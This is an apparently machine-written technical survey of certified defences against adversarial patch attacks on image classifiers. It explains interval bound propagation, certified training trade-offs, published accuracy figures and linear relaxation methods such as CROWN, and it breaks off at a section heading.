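# Provable Defences Against Adversarial Patches: Bound Propagation, Restricted Architectures and Their Cost in Accuracy

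## Patch attacks and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a small, contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets to make a computer vision system err. The usual target in research is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) traces the patch to 2017, when Tom Brown and colleagues used one to make a classifier misidentify the object in a picture. Earlier attacks had mostly made faint changes to every pixel. A patch changes only a small part of the picture and is easy to see, but anyone can print it and stick it on an object.

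A certified defence against patches provides a proof that, for a particular image, no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's label, whatever the patch contains and wherever it lies.

### The attack

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) assumes a strong attacker. The attacker can place a square patch of fixed size anywhere in the image, even over the object, and can set each pixel value inside it to anything from 0 to 1, the full range. The attacker also knows the whole model, including its weights and any defence in front of it (the white-box setting).

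In symbols, let x be the clean image, P a grid of the same size with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and q the attacker's pixels. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ q,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Let A(x) be the set of all images x′ that the attacker can make from x by varying P and q. A classifier F is robust at x if F(x′) equals the true label y for all x′ in A(x). Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, locate the difficulty in the words "for all". A 5×5 patch on a colour image has 75 numbers in it. With 256 possible levels for each, the attacker has more than 10^180 patches to choose from at every location, so nobody can check them one at a time.

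Patches also work on consumer products, though unevenly. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed patterns on umbrellas and opened them towards drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone keeps a box around its target in the video and flies so that the box stays the same size. The pattern makes the tracking software lock onto a small part of the umbrella, so the box shrinks and the drone moves closer, as though the person were moving away. In ten flights with each drone model, the umbrella brought a DJI Mini 4 Pro within net-gun range (nine metres) six times, and led to a crash six times with a DJI Neo and eight times with a HoverAir. Only one of the printed patterns, which resembles a standing person, worked on these drones.

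Production cars have held up better against sticker attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on the sign recognition of four production cars, using STOP and 25 mph signs. Two of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked, and both hid a STOP sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models. One likely reason is that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work throughout the approach.

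In both studies the attackers lacked the commercial systems' weights, so they made their patterns on public models and relied on the effect transferring, which it often did not. The formal model deliberately assumes a stronger, white-box attacker, because a guarantee should not depend on secrecy. In other respects the model covers less than real attacks do. The drones run trackers, and Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence designed for trackers. Most certificates also cover only a single patch of about 2% of the pixels, but, as Xiang and colleagues point out, a real attacker could use several, and a patch on a sign fills more of the image as the car approaches.

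### Two defences that broke

The first defences against patches tried to find and remove the patch before classification. Two of them had good results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, measures how strongly the classifier's error depends on each pixel. Pixels in and around a patch tend to have a large effect, so the defence blanks out regions where influential pixels cluster. Local gradient smoothing, which Muzammal Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2019, relies on the tendency of neighbouring pixels in a patch to differ sharply in value. It multiplies each pixel by one minus a scaled measure of these local differences, which dims the busy areas and leaves smooth ones nearly unchanged.

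Chiang and colleagues attacked both defences with the iterative fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that repeatedly computes which direction of change in each pixel would increase the classifier's error and moves the pixels a small step that way. When the attack ignored the defence, they roughly reproduced the good published results. They then adapted the attack to each defence. For local gradient smoothing, they computed the directions through the smoothing step as well. The blanking step in digital watermarking has no useful derivative, so they ran it normally in the forward calculation and treated it as if it did nothing in the backward one. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that the defended classifiers still labelled correctly.

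| Defence | Attack takes the defence into account? | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

This attacker could put patches only in the corners of the picture, where they rarely cover the object. (A 42×42 square is 2% of a 299×299 picture and 3.5% of a 224×224 one.) Neither defence changed between the two measurements; only the attack improved. The 14% figure isn't final either, because a better attack might lower it further. Chiang and colleagues concluded that a defence should come with a guarantee that does not depend on how good the attacker's optimiser is.

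### What certified accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it classifies correctly when the attacker picks the worst allowed patch for each image. Researchers want to know accuracy under attack, but nobody can compute it exactly in a reasonable time for a general neural network, because finding the worst patch is a hard optimisation problem with many local optima.

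What researchers can measure lies on either side of it. Empirical accuracy is the share of images still correct after some particular attack. That attack may have missed the worst patch, so empirical accuracy can only be too high. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the model is correct and a proof rules out every allowed patch. Each of those images survives the worst patch by definition, while others may survive it too without anyone having a proof, so certified accuracy can only be too low:

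certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ empirical accuracy.

Chiang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with their own certified defence. Against 5×5 patches, its certified accuracy was 62.0% and its empirical accuracy, measured on a sample of 400 images, was 66.1%. Its true accuracy under attack is somewhere between the two. The classifiers in the table above have no certified lower bound, so their true accuracy could be as low as zero.

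Clean accuracy is also an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest attack, since an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. A certified defence with poor clean accuracy therefore has poor certified accuracy too, and any defence that scores higher under attack than on clean images has been tested with too weak an attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, Chiang and colleagues found that digital watermarking had a clean accuracy of 45.3% but scored 59.3% against 5×5 patches from an attack that ignored the defence. The patches raised accuracy because the defence always blanks out some region, and without a patch to remove, it deleted parts of the object. An attack that took the defence into account reduced accuracy to 15.6%.

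A certificate for a square patch also covers every shape that fits inside the square. Suppose a round sticker lies within a 5×5 square. The attacker could produce the same image with the full square by leaving the pixels outside the sticker at their original values. The images reachable with the sticker are therefore a subset of A(x), so a proof about all of A(x) covers them. For the same reason, a certificate for a large square covers all smaller ones. A line 25 pixels long has as many pixels as a 5×5 square but does not fit inside one, so the certificate gives no guarantee against it.

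So far the guarantee has been *certified recovery*, meaning that the defended model still returns the correct label with the patch present. *Certified detection* is a weaker guarantee that any patch which changes the label will trigger an alarm. Detection is easier to prove, and it is enough where a person can take over. But an attacker can shut the system down by repeatedly triggering the alarm. A detector may also raise false alarms on clean images, which should count against its clean accuracy. Certified accuracies for recovery and detection are not comparable, even at the same patch size.

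To compute certified accuracy, researchers normally take clean test images with known labels and, for each one, try to prove that all its patched versions keep that label. A system in use, however, may receive a picture that already has a patch on it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier recovery defences based on masking cannot certify such a picture if its patch fools the underlying classifier. The defence will still return the right label if the clean original was certifiable, but the user gets no certificate. Certified accuracy is therefore best read as a statistic about a test set, since only some defences can also certify a picture that may already be patched.

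### Features, receptive fields and local scores

Proofs against patches rely on the patch being confined to one region of the picture, so it matters how a network combines information from different regions. A computer stores a colour picture as three grids of numbers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, say 3×3, across the picture, and at each position multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The results form a new grid, whose entries are called features. One grid might have high values wherever the picture has a vertical edge. A convolutional network stacks many layers of convolutions, with a simple nonlinear step between them (usually replacing negative numbers with zero), so later features combine earlier ones.

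The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input picture that can influence it. After one 3×3 convolution, it is 3×3 pixels. A feature in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of first-layer features, so its receptive field is 5×5 pixels, and a third layer widens this to 7×7. The receptive field grows much faster when layers move their grid by two pixels at a time. Xiang and colleagues give the final receptive field of ResNet-50, a widely used network, as 483×483 pixels, more than twice the width of the usual 224×224 input. In principle, a patch in one corner can therefore alter features anywhere in the last layer. In practice, most of the influence on a feature comes from a much smaller area, but a proof has to allow for the whole receptive field. Xiang and colleagues list it as an open question whether a certificate could make use of this difference.

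A network can compute a score for every class at each position in its last grid. If the receptive field is small, this is a *local score*, a score for the whole picture based on one small region. The *aggregation* is the rule that turns local scores into a single prediction. ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions and then scores the average, which is equivalent to averaging the scores because the scoring step is linear. Averaging is a poor choice against patches because nothing limits how large one score can get, so a few corrupted positions can outweigh all the others.

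A vote is safer, because each position counts once however extreme its score. If a classifier votes on every 5×5 window of a 32×32 picture, there are 28 window positions along each side, or 784 windows in total. A 5×5 patch overlaps at most 9 positions along each side, so it reaches at most 81 windows. Each vote the attacker changes can move from the true class to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. If the true class leads every rival by more than 162 votes on the clean picture, no patch can overturn the result. This is a complete certificate, and it requires no knowledge of what the network computes inside a window. Wider windows give a classifier a better chance of recognising anything, but they weaken the certificate. With windows 15 pixels wide, there are only 18 positions along each side, and a patch near the middle of the picture touches all 324 windows, so no lead is large enough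 to guarantee the result.

### Datasets and patch sizes

Results on certified patch defences come mostly from four collections of pictures.

| Dataset | Contents | Picture size | Usual patch | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28×28, grey | 2×2 or 5×5 | 0.5% or 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32, colour | 2×2 or 5×5 | 0.4% or 2.4% |
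| ImageNette | Ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes | 224×224, colour | 32×32 | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 224×224, colour | 32×32 | 2.0% |

The shares in the last column are similar for the larger patches, but the problems are not equally hard. Blind guessing scores 10% on the first three datasets and 0.1% on ImageNet, so a certified accuracy of 25% is 2.5 times chance on the first three and 250 times chance on ImageNet. ImageNet also has more places to put a patch. An n×n patch fits into an m×m picture in (m − n + 1)² ways, which is 784 for a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 and 37,249 for a 32×32 patch on ImageNet. A method that needs a separate calculation for every location therefore has to do far more calculations per picture on ImageNet.

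### Two routes to a proof

One way to certify an image is to bound the values the network computes. For a given patch location, the method lets every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1, keeps the other pixels fixed, and computes lower and upper bounds on each value in the network, layer by layer. This gives a lower bound on the margin, which is the true class's score minus a rival's. If that bound is positive for every rival class and every patch location, the image is certified. This is interval bound propagation, which Chiang and colleagues used to build the first certified patch defence. It places few restrictions on the network's design, but the bounds are usually loose and tend to get looser as they pass through more layers. Loose bounds never certify a vulnerable image, but they do leave some robust images uncertified.

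The other route is to build the network so that a patch affects few features, using small receptive fields and an aggregation that limits how much each local score can contribute. The proof is then close to the vote count above and takes almost no computation, but every local score has to come from a small piece of the picture. Masking-based defences avoid that restriction by covering parts of the input and comparing the predictions of an otherwise ordinary classifier, but they have to run the classifier many times per picture.

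## Interval bound propagation, the first certified patch defence

Before interval bound propagation (IBP) was applied to patches, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to train networks that withstand small changes to every pixel. Chiang and colleagues kept the layer-by-layer bounds and changed only the input ranges. They let the pixels under the patch take any value in the full range and held the other pixels fixed.

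### The interval rules

A network alternates between linear layers and simple nonlinear steps, so the method needs only two rules. A linear layer, which may be a convolution, turns a list of values z into Wz + b, where W is a grid of weights and b a list of constants. Suppose each input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Its midpoint and radius are

μ = (u + l)/2 and r = (u − l)/2.

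The midpoints and radii of the outputs are then

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the same grid of weights without its minus signs. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The radius ignores signs because an input that can move by r in either direction moves the output by up to |w|r in either direction, whether the weight w is positive or negative.

Take a unit that computes 2a − 3b + 1, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The midpoints of the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, so the output midpoint is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.1. The input radii are 0.5 and 0.1, so the output radius is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The output therefore lies between −0.2 and 2.4.

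The usual nonlinear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so applying the ReLU to both ends of the interval gives the new bounds. Here [−0.2, 2.4] becomes [0, 2.4].

According to Gowal and colleagues, computing a full set of bounds with these rules takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, one for the midpoints and one for the radii. The rules are exact for a single unit whose inputs vary independently, as a and b did above. Beyond the first layer, however, a unit's inputs usually depend on the same pixels and so do not vary independently. The intervals do not capture this dependence, so the bounds become loose.

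### A safe prediction without a certificate

A network with one patched pixel is enough to show the problem. Let the pixel's value p be anything from 0 to 1, and let the network have two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(p − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − p),

with a margin of 0.7 − h₁ − h₂.

Only h₁ is active when p is above 0.5, and only h₂ is active when p is below 0.5. Their sum is the distance between p and 0.5, which is at most 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so no choice of p changes the prediction.

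The interval rules, however, give a negative lower bound on the margin. The quantity p − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₁ lies in [0, 0.5]. By the same steps, h₂ also lies in [0, 0.5]. The lowest margin consistent with these two intervals is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.3. No input reaches this margin, because h₁ equals 0.5 only at p = 1 and h₂ only at p = 0. IBP therefore cannot certify this prediction, although it is safe.

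*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with two inputs. The true class always wins by at least 0.3, but the interval bound on its margin is −0.6. Such errors build up in a real network because each layer starts from intervals that the previous layer has already made too wide.

### One patch location, then all of them

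For a single patch location, the pixels under the patch start with the interval [0, 1], and all other pixels start with zero-width intervals. After one layer of 3×3 convolutions, a 5×5 patch affects the features at 7×7 positions, while the rest still have zero-width intervals. A second such layer widens the affected area to 9×9. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so the uncertainty spreads to all values.

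The simplest lower bound on the margin over rival class k is the lower bound on the true class's score minus the upper bound on the rival's. Chiang and colleagues use a tighter version from Gowal and colleagues. It merges the last layer and the subtraction, which are both linear, into a single linear step before applying the interval rule. Suppose the true score is 2h and the rival's is h, for a feature h between 1 and 3. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 2 − 3 = −1. Merging them first gives 2h − h = h, which is at least 1. The two-unit network above already has its margin in merged form, so merging does not tighten its bound.

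Call the resulting bound d_k(ℓ), for rival k and patch location ℓ. The attacker chooses the location, so the certificate has to use the worst one:

d_k = min over ℓ of d_k(ℓ).

The image is certified if it is correctly classified and d_k is positive for every rival class k. The test takes one bound calculation per patch location, or (m − n + 1)² in total. A 5×5 patch needs 576 calculations on MNIST and 784 on CIFAR-10, while a 2×2 patch needs 729 and 961.

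Only the certificate requires this much computation. To classify a picture, the defended network runs once, like any other network, because the defence consists entirely of the values of its weights. The test also works on a picture that may already carry a patch. If such a picture passes, the network is proven to give the same label to every picture that differs from it only inside one patch of the allowed size, including the clean original.

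### Training a network for its own certificate

IBP bounds can be very weak on a network that has had ordinary training. The remedy is certified training, which includes the bound in the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises a loss that is small when the true class's score is well above the others. Chiang and colleagues use the same kind of loss but replace the actual margins with the worst-case ones:

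loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−d_k)),

where the sum runs over all rival classes. A rival with a large positive d_k adds almost nothing to the loss, and one with a negative d_k adds a lot. All steps in the bound have usable derivatives, so the standard training procedure can adjust the weights to raise the worst-case margins.

In the two-unit network, such an adjustment might reduce the weight on each unit from 1 to 0.6. The interval bound would then rise from −0.3 to 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, which certifies the prediction. The attack was already harmless before the change. Training has made the network easier to prove safe by reducing the influence of two units that may have helped tell the classes apart.

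Training directly on this loss is unstable. Chiang and colleagues therefore start with zero-width intervals and slowly widen them, reaching full width after 61 of 100 passes through the training pictures on MNIST and after 121 of 200 on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues had also included the ordinary loss, ending with equal weights on the two losses. Chiang and colleagues left it out because it did not improve their certificates, so by the end of training, accuracy on clean pictures affects their loss only through the worst case. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is still at the core of all recent leading certified training methods.

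### Cheaper training on some of the locations

All-patch training uses the minimum over every patch location, so each CIFAR-10 image needs hundreds of bound calculations every time it is used in training. Chiang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this computation during training, but they always checked every location when measuring certified accuracy.

Random-patch training picks a few locations at random for each picture and takes the minimum over those.

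Guided-patch training tries to pick the harmful patch locations. For each rival class, only one location sets the worst-case margin, so at most as many locations matter as there are classes. A second network, a U-Net, whose output grid is as detailed as its input, predicts the margin bound for every location and class. The method then samples one location per class, favouring those with the worst predicted bounds, and calculates the actual bounds there. It uses these to train both the classifier and the U-Net.

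Bound pooling keeps all the patch locations but merges neighbouring ones after the first layer, replacing the intervals for each block of adjacent positions with a single interval wide enough to contain them all. The remaining layers then run once per block. The resulting bound is still valid, but looser.

The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. The number in brackets is how many locations per picture each training step uses. All rows but the last are averages over three small networks: one fully connected, one with two convolutional layers and one with four. The last row is the best large network, which has five wide convolutional layers and 17 million weights.

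| Training | MNIST 2×2 | MNIST 5×5 | CIFAR-10 2×2 | CIFAR-10 5×5 | GPU-hours, CIFAR-10 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-patch | 98.5 / 91.5 | 92.0 / 60.4 | 50.9 / 39.9 | 33.5 / 22.0 | 45.8 |
| Random (1) | 98.5 / 82.9 | 96.9 / 24.1 | 53.6 / 21.6 | 43.6 / 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Random (5) | 98.6 / 86.6 | 95.8 / 42.1 | 52.9 / 32.3 | 39.0 / 14.6 | 0.7 |
| Random (10) | 98.6 / 87.7 | 95.6 / 49.6 | 51.9 / 35.6 | 38.8 / 18.6 | 0.8 |
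| Guided (10) | 98.6 / 88.9 | 95.0 / 53.1 | 52.4 / 36.0 | 37.9 / 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Large network | – | – | 65.8 / 51.9 | 47.8 / 30.3 | 15.4 |

For a network of a given size, all-patch training certifies the most images, but it takes more than 50 times as long as training on ten random locations. Chiang and colleagues got better results by using the training time on a larger network. Training the large network on 20 random locations took 15.4 hours and certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, compared with 25.0% for the best small network under all-patch training. They did not try all-patch training on the large network, which they estimated would take about 360 hours, apparently with four graphics cards running at once. The method's limit may therefore be higher than 30.3%. For the small network with four convolutional layers, going from ten random locations to all of them added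 three percentage points.

Guiding training with the U-Net helped little overall. On the small networks, guided training beat random training by 3.5 points on MNIST with 5×5 patches, but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where it took more than four times as long. With the large network and 5×5 patches, guided training did slightly worse than random choice, at 29.6% against 30.3% with 20 locations.

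Some later papers misquote the large network's certified accuracy. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give it as 30.8%, as do *PatchCleanser* (2021) and *PatchCensor* (2021). The original figure is 30.3%, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, and *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) quote correctly. The half-point difference doesn't affect any comparison. There is a larger discrepancy in the training times. Levine and Feizi cite 8.4 GPU-hours for all-patch training on MNIST with 5×5 patches, a figure from the summary table of Chiang and colleagues. The times for the individual networks, in the appendix of the same paper, average 33.6 hours, exactly four times as much, so the 8.4 hours look like elapsed time on four GPUs.

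### Why more locations mean more certificates and lower clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, training on all 784 patch locations instead of one random location raises certified accuracy from 6.1% to 22.0% but lowers clean accuracy from 43.6% to 33.5%.

The rise follows from the certification test, which an image fails if even one location has a non-positive bound. Suppose 8 of an image's 784 locations fail. A single random location has about a 1% chance of being one of them, and ten random locations have about a 10% chance of including at least one. Training on random locations will therefore usually give this image a low loss and do little to fix the failing locations, even though the image can't be certified. All-patch training includes those locations every time.

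With one random location, the fully connected network certified 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, while the convolutional networks certified 7.1% and 11.0%. One possible reason is that a convolution uses the same weights at every position, so training on a patch in one place also changes how the network handles patches elsewhere. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network did best of the three on MNIST with a single location.

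Clean accuracy falls when training covers more patch locations. The worst-case margin is a minimum over those locations, so adding locations can lower it but never raise it, and a lower margin means a higher loss for the same weights. Training can reduce that loss only by limiting how far a patch at any of the locations could move the scores. A classifier that recognises a cat mainly by its head has a poor worst-case margin for patches over the head, however reliable the head is in clean pictures. Training weakens the classifier's dependence on the head, and on any other small region, so it loses some of its best evidence.

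The loose bounds reduce accuracy further because training has to counter attacks that exist only in the interval calculation, as in the two-unit network. The bound-pooling experiments nearly isolate this effect, since pooling covers the same patch locations with wider intervals. The table shows results for the network with four convolutional layers and 5×5 patches, again with clean accuracy first.

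| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All-patch, no pooling | 90.0 / 59.7 | 34.0 / 25.0 |
| Pooling blocks of 2×2 locations | 85.2 / 54.2 | 32.4 / 24.2 |
| Pooling blocks of 4×4 locations | 70.4 / 38.3 | 28.3 / 20.6 |

The attacker is the same in all three rows, but on MNIST the looser bounds lowered clean accuracy by almost 20 points and certified accuracy by over 21. Covering more locations also lowers clean accuracy, but it raises certified accuracy. Pooling saved little time as well. On CIFAR-10, the 4×4 blocks cut training from 18.6 to 13.6 hours, while ten random locations took one hour and gave a slightly higher certified accuracy (21.9%).

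The loss of accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. On MNIST, all-patch training against 2×2 patches left clean accuracy unchanged at 98.5%, since four pixels rarely hide which digit an image shows. On CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues put the large network's clean accuracy without the defence at around 89%. It falls to 65.8% for the version certified against 2×2 patches and to 47.8% for the 5×5 version, a loss of about 41 points.

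IBP training seems to cause much of this loss whatever the attack. Mao and colleagues used it to train a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against attacks that can change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range. The network reached 47.4% clean accuracy and 34.2% certified accuracy, close to the results against patches. They attribute the loss to the strong constraints that training puts on the weights to make the interval bounds tight.

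### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Loose bounds could also lower certified accuracy by failing to certify images that are in fact safe. Chiang and colleagues attacked their trained networks to see how large this effect might be. They used the same standard attack as in their tests of earlier defences, on 400 random images, with patches anywhere in the image. The figures are percentages, and all the networks are small.

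| Dataset and patch | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | IBP, clean | IBP, attacked | IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×2 | 98.4 | 80.1 | 98.5 | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| MNIST 5×5 | 98.5 | 3.3 | 92.9 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 2×2 | 66.3 | 25.4 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-10 5×5 | 66.5 | 0.4 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 24.9 |

The true accuracy under attack lies between the last two columns, which are never more than 4.2 points apart. With only 400 images, the attacked figures have a margin of error of up to about five points, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or close to zero. A better attack could only narrow it. Few safe images therefore lack a certificate after certified training. Gowal and colleagues had found the same for faint changes to every pixel, where the bounds are weak on an arbitrary network but become fairly tight on one trained with them.

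In the last row, the defended network's clean accuracy is about 33 points lower than the undefended network's. Its certified accuracy is a further nine points lower, and the attack succeeded on about half of the images that make up this gap. The looseness of IBP therefore lowers accuracy mainly during training, by constraining the weights the network learns. A more precise check on the finished network could raise certified accuracy by at most about four points, subject to sampling error.

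### Other shapes and scattered pixels

Shapes that do not fit inside the certified square, such as a line of 25 pixels, need separate certificates. IBP can provide them because it needs only a list of the pixels the attacker controls. Chiang and colleagues took networks trained on squares and calculated separate bounds for rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms.

On CIFAR-10, the large network certified 30.3% of images against 25-pixel squares, 30.7% against parallelograms, 30.1% against diamonds and 29.0% against lines. The figure for rectangles was lower, at 25.1%, partly because it is for the worst of several rectangles, some of which had slightly more than 25 pixels. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for the square to 32.4% for a 25-pixel line. Chiang and colleagues attributed this mainly to the small overlap between lines and the squares used in training. For shapes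 of four pixels, certified accuracy on MNIST was at least as high as for the square.

They also considered an attacker who can change any k pixels, which need not be adjacent. There are too many combinations to check one by one, but a bound on the first layer covers them all at once. Changing a pixel moves a first-layer unit by at most the absolute value of its weight on that pixel, so changing any k pixels moves the unit by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. This gives each unit an interval that holds for every choice of pixels, and the usual rules propagate these intervals through the remaining layers in a single pass.

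On MNIST, this one pass certified 90.8% of images against any four changed pixels. That includes every 2×2 patch, for which the location-by-location method certified only slightly more, 91.5%, using 729 separate calculations. But the shortcut worked well only for the fully connected network. It bounds each first-layer unit separately, as if the changed pixels were the ones that affect that unit most. A unit in a 3×3 convolution has only nine weights per input grid, so four pixels can control much of its value, and the next layer receives intervals as wide as if the attacker had changed four pixels in every window at once. With a 3×3 convolutional network, certified accuracy on MNIST fell to 75.9%. On CIFAR-10, with ten changed pixels, the fully connected network certified 25.6% and a convolutional one 13.8%, even with first-layer windows of 11×11. Chiang and colleagues tested no more than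 ten changed pixels, far fewer than the 1,024 in a typical ImageNet patch.

### Large images

Chiang and colleagues wrote that the defence in its current form was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". Later papers did not try it there, and *PatchGuard* and *PatchCleanser* mark IBP as computationally infeasible on both ImageNet and ImageNette.

The number of locations is part of the reason. A 32×32 patch on ImageNet has 37,249 possible locations, about 48 times as many as the 784 for a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, and each needs a pass over 49 times as many pixels. A convolutional network of the same depth and width therefore needs over 2,300 times as much arithmetic per picture. ImageNet also has about 1.3 million training pictures, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10, so one round of all-patch training would take around 60,000 times as much arithmetic.

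Random-patch training avoids most of this because the number of locations it uses doesn't depend on the size of the picture. Guided training would not, because it draws one location per class, or 1,000 per picture on ImageNet, and its U-Net would have to predict over 37 million margins. Whatever the training method, a certificate still requires bounds for all 37,249 locations, though researchers could limit the computation by certifying only a sample of the test pictures.

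A faster computer would not tighten the bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with IBP on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels, against changes of at most 1/255 of the range to each pixel. IBP certified about 6% of the test pictures, well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but the changes were so small that a person would hardly notice them. A patch changes far fewer pixels, but IBP has to give each of them an interval covering the entire range from 0 to 1.

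## Tighter linear relaxations and the obstacles to using them on large images

An interval gives the range of a unit's value, but not which pixel values produce the extremes. Linear relaxation keeps part of that information by bounding each unit with linear functions of the previous layer, so when one pixel affects two units that counteract each other, the effects can cancel. Most current verification tools use this idea, but researchers have mainly applied it to faint changes across the whole image, and patches have proved harder to handle.

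### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. Such a unit is called stable, and a linear function describes it exactly. A unit is unstable if l is below 0 and u is above it. Its graph then has a bend at zero, and the straight line joining the two ends of the graph gives an upper bound:

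ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower bounds are ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Together with the upper bound, these lines form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Many methods use a single lower line αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, as Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) do in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*.

In the earlier example with one patched pixel p, the hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(p − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − p), and the margin is 0.7 − h₁ − h₂. Both ReLU inputs lie in [−0.5, 0.5], so the formula gives

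h₁ ≤ 0.5p and h₂ ≤ 0.5(1 − p).

These two bounds add up to 0.5 for every p, so the margin is at least 0.2, which is its true minimum. The interval rules gave −0.3 because they allowed both units to reach 0.5 at once. Under the linear bounds, h₁ can reach 0.5 only at p = 1, where the bound on h₂ is 0.

The lines are still not exact, since at p = 0.5 both units are 0 but each upper bound is 0.25. This slack does not affect the result here because the margin is smallest at p = 0 and p = 1, where the bounds are exact. In a deeper network, the next layer's bounds would include this slack and add more.

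### Working backwards from the margin

To cover a whole network, a method has to chain these lines together. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes two ways to do so. A forward method expresses each unit's bounds in terms of the pixels, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. A backward method starts at the output. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, works backwards. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and then repeats two steps, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) also uses:

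- Replace each unit with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the margin, units with negative coefficients need their upper lines and units with positive coefficients their lower lines.
- Write each unit's input z in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients.

Once only pixel values remain, the bound has the form margin ≥ a·x + c, with one coefficient in a for each pixel value. For a patch at a known location, the worst case leaves pixels outside the patch unchanged and sets each pixel value inside it to 0 if its coefficient is positive and to 1 if it is negative. CROWN adds up the coefficients before taking this worst case, so opposing effects can cancel, whereas IBP takes the worst case at every unit.

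The upper lines depend on l and u, so CROWN computes these for every hidden unit by running the same backward calculation from each one in turn. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, takes l and u from IBP and runs the backward calculation only from the margins. The software library auto_LiRPA automates such calculations for many kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers.

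These methods differ greatly in how much computation they require. For a ten-class network with seven layers of 200 units, IBP takes about two passes through the network. CROWN-IBP takes about 11, because it adds a backward pass for each of the nine rival classes. Full CROWN needs backward passes for the upper and lower bounds of all 1,400 units, each through a little under half the network on average, which is roughly the arithmetic of 1,200 complete passes. A convolutional network can have tens of thousands of units in a single layer. With patches, l and u also change with the patch location, so the whole calculation must be repeated for each location.

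*FocusBranch* (2026) considers an attacker who can change any k pixels, anywhere in the image. Once it has the final linear function, it computes how much each pixel could lower the bound and adds up the k largest contributions. This covers every choice of pixels without checking each one separately. One could do something similar for patches by adding up the contributions inside each possible square. But the linear function would then have to hold for every patch location at once, so each unit's l and u would have to cover the worst location for that unit. Chiang and colleagues' bound pooling widened intervals in a similar way, which greatly reduced accuracy.

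### A limit to relaxing one unit at a time

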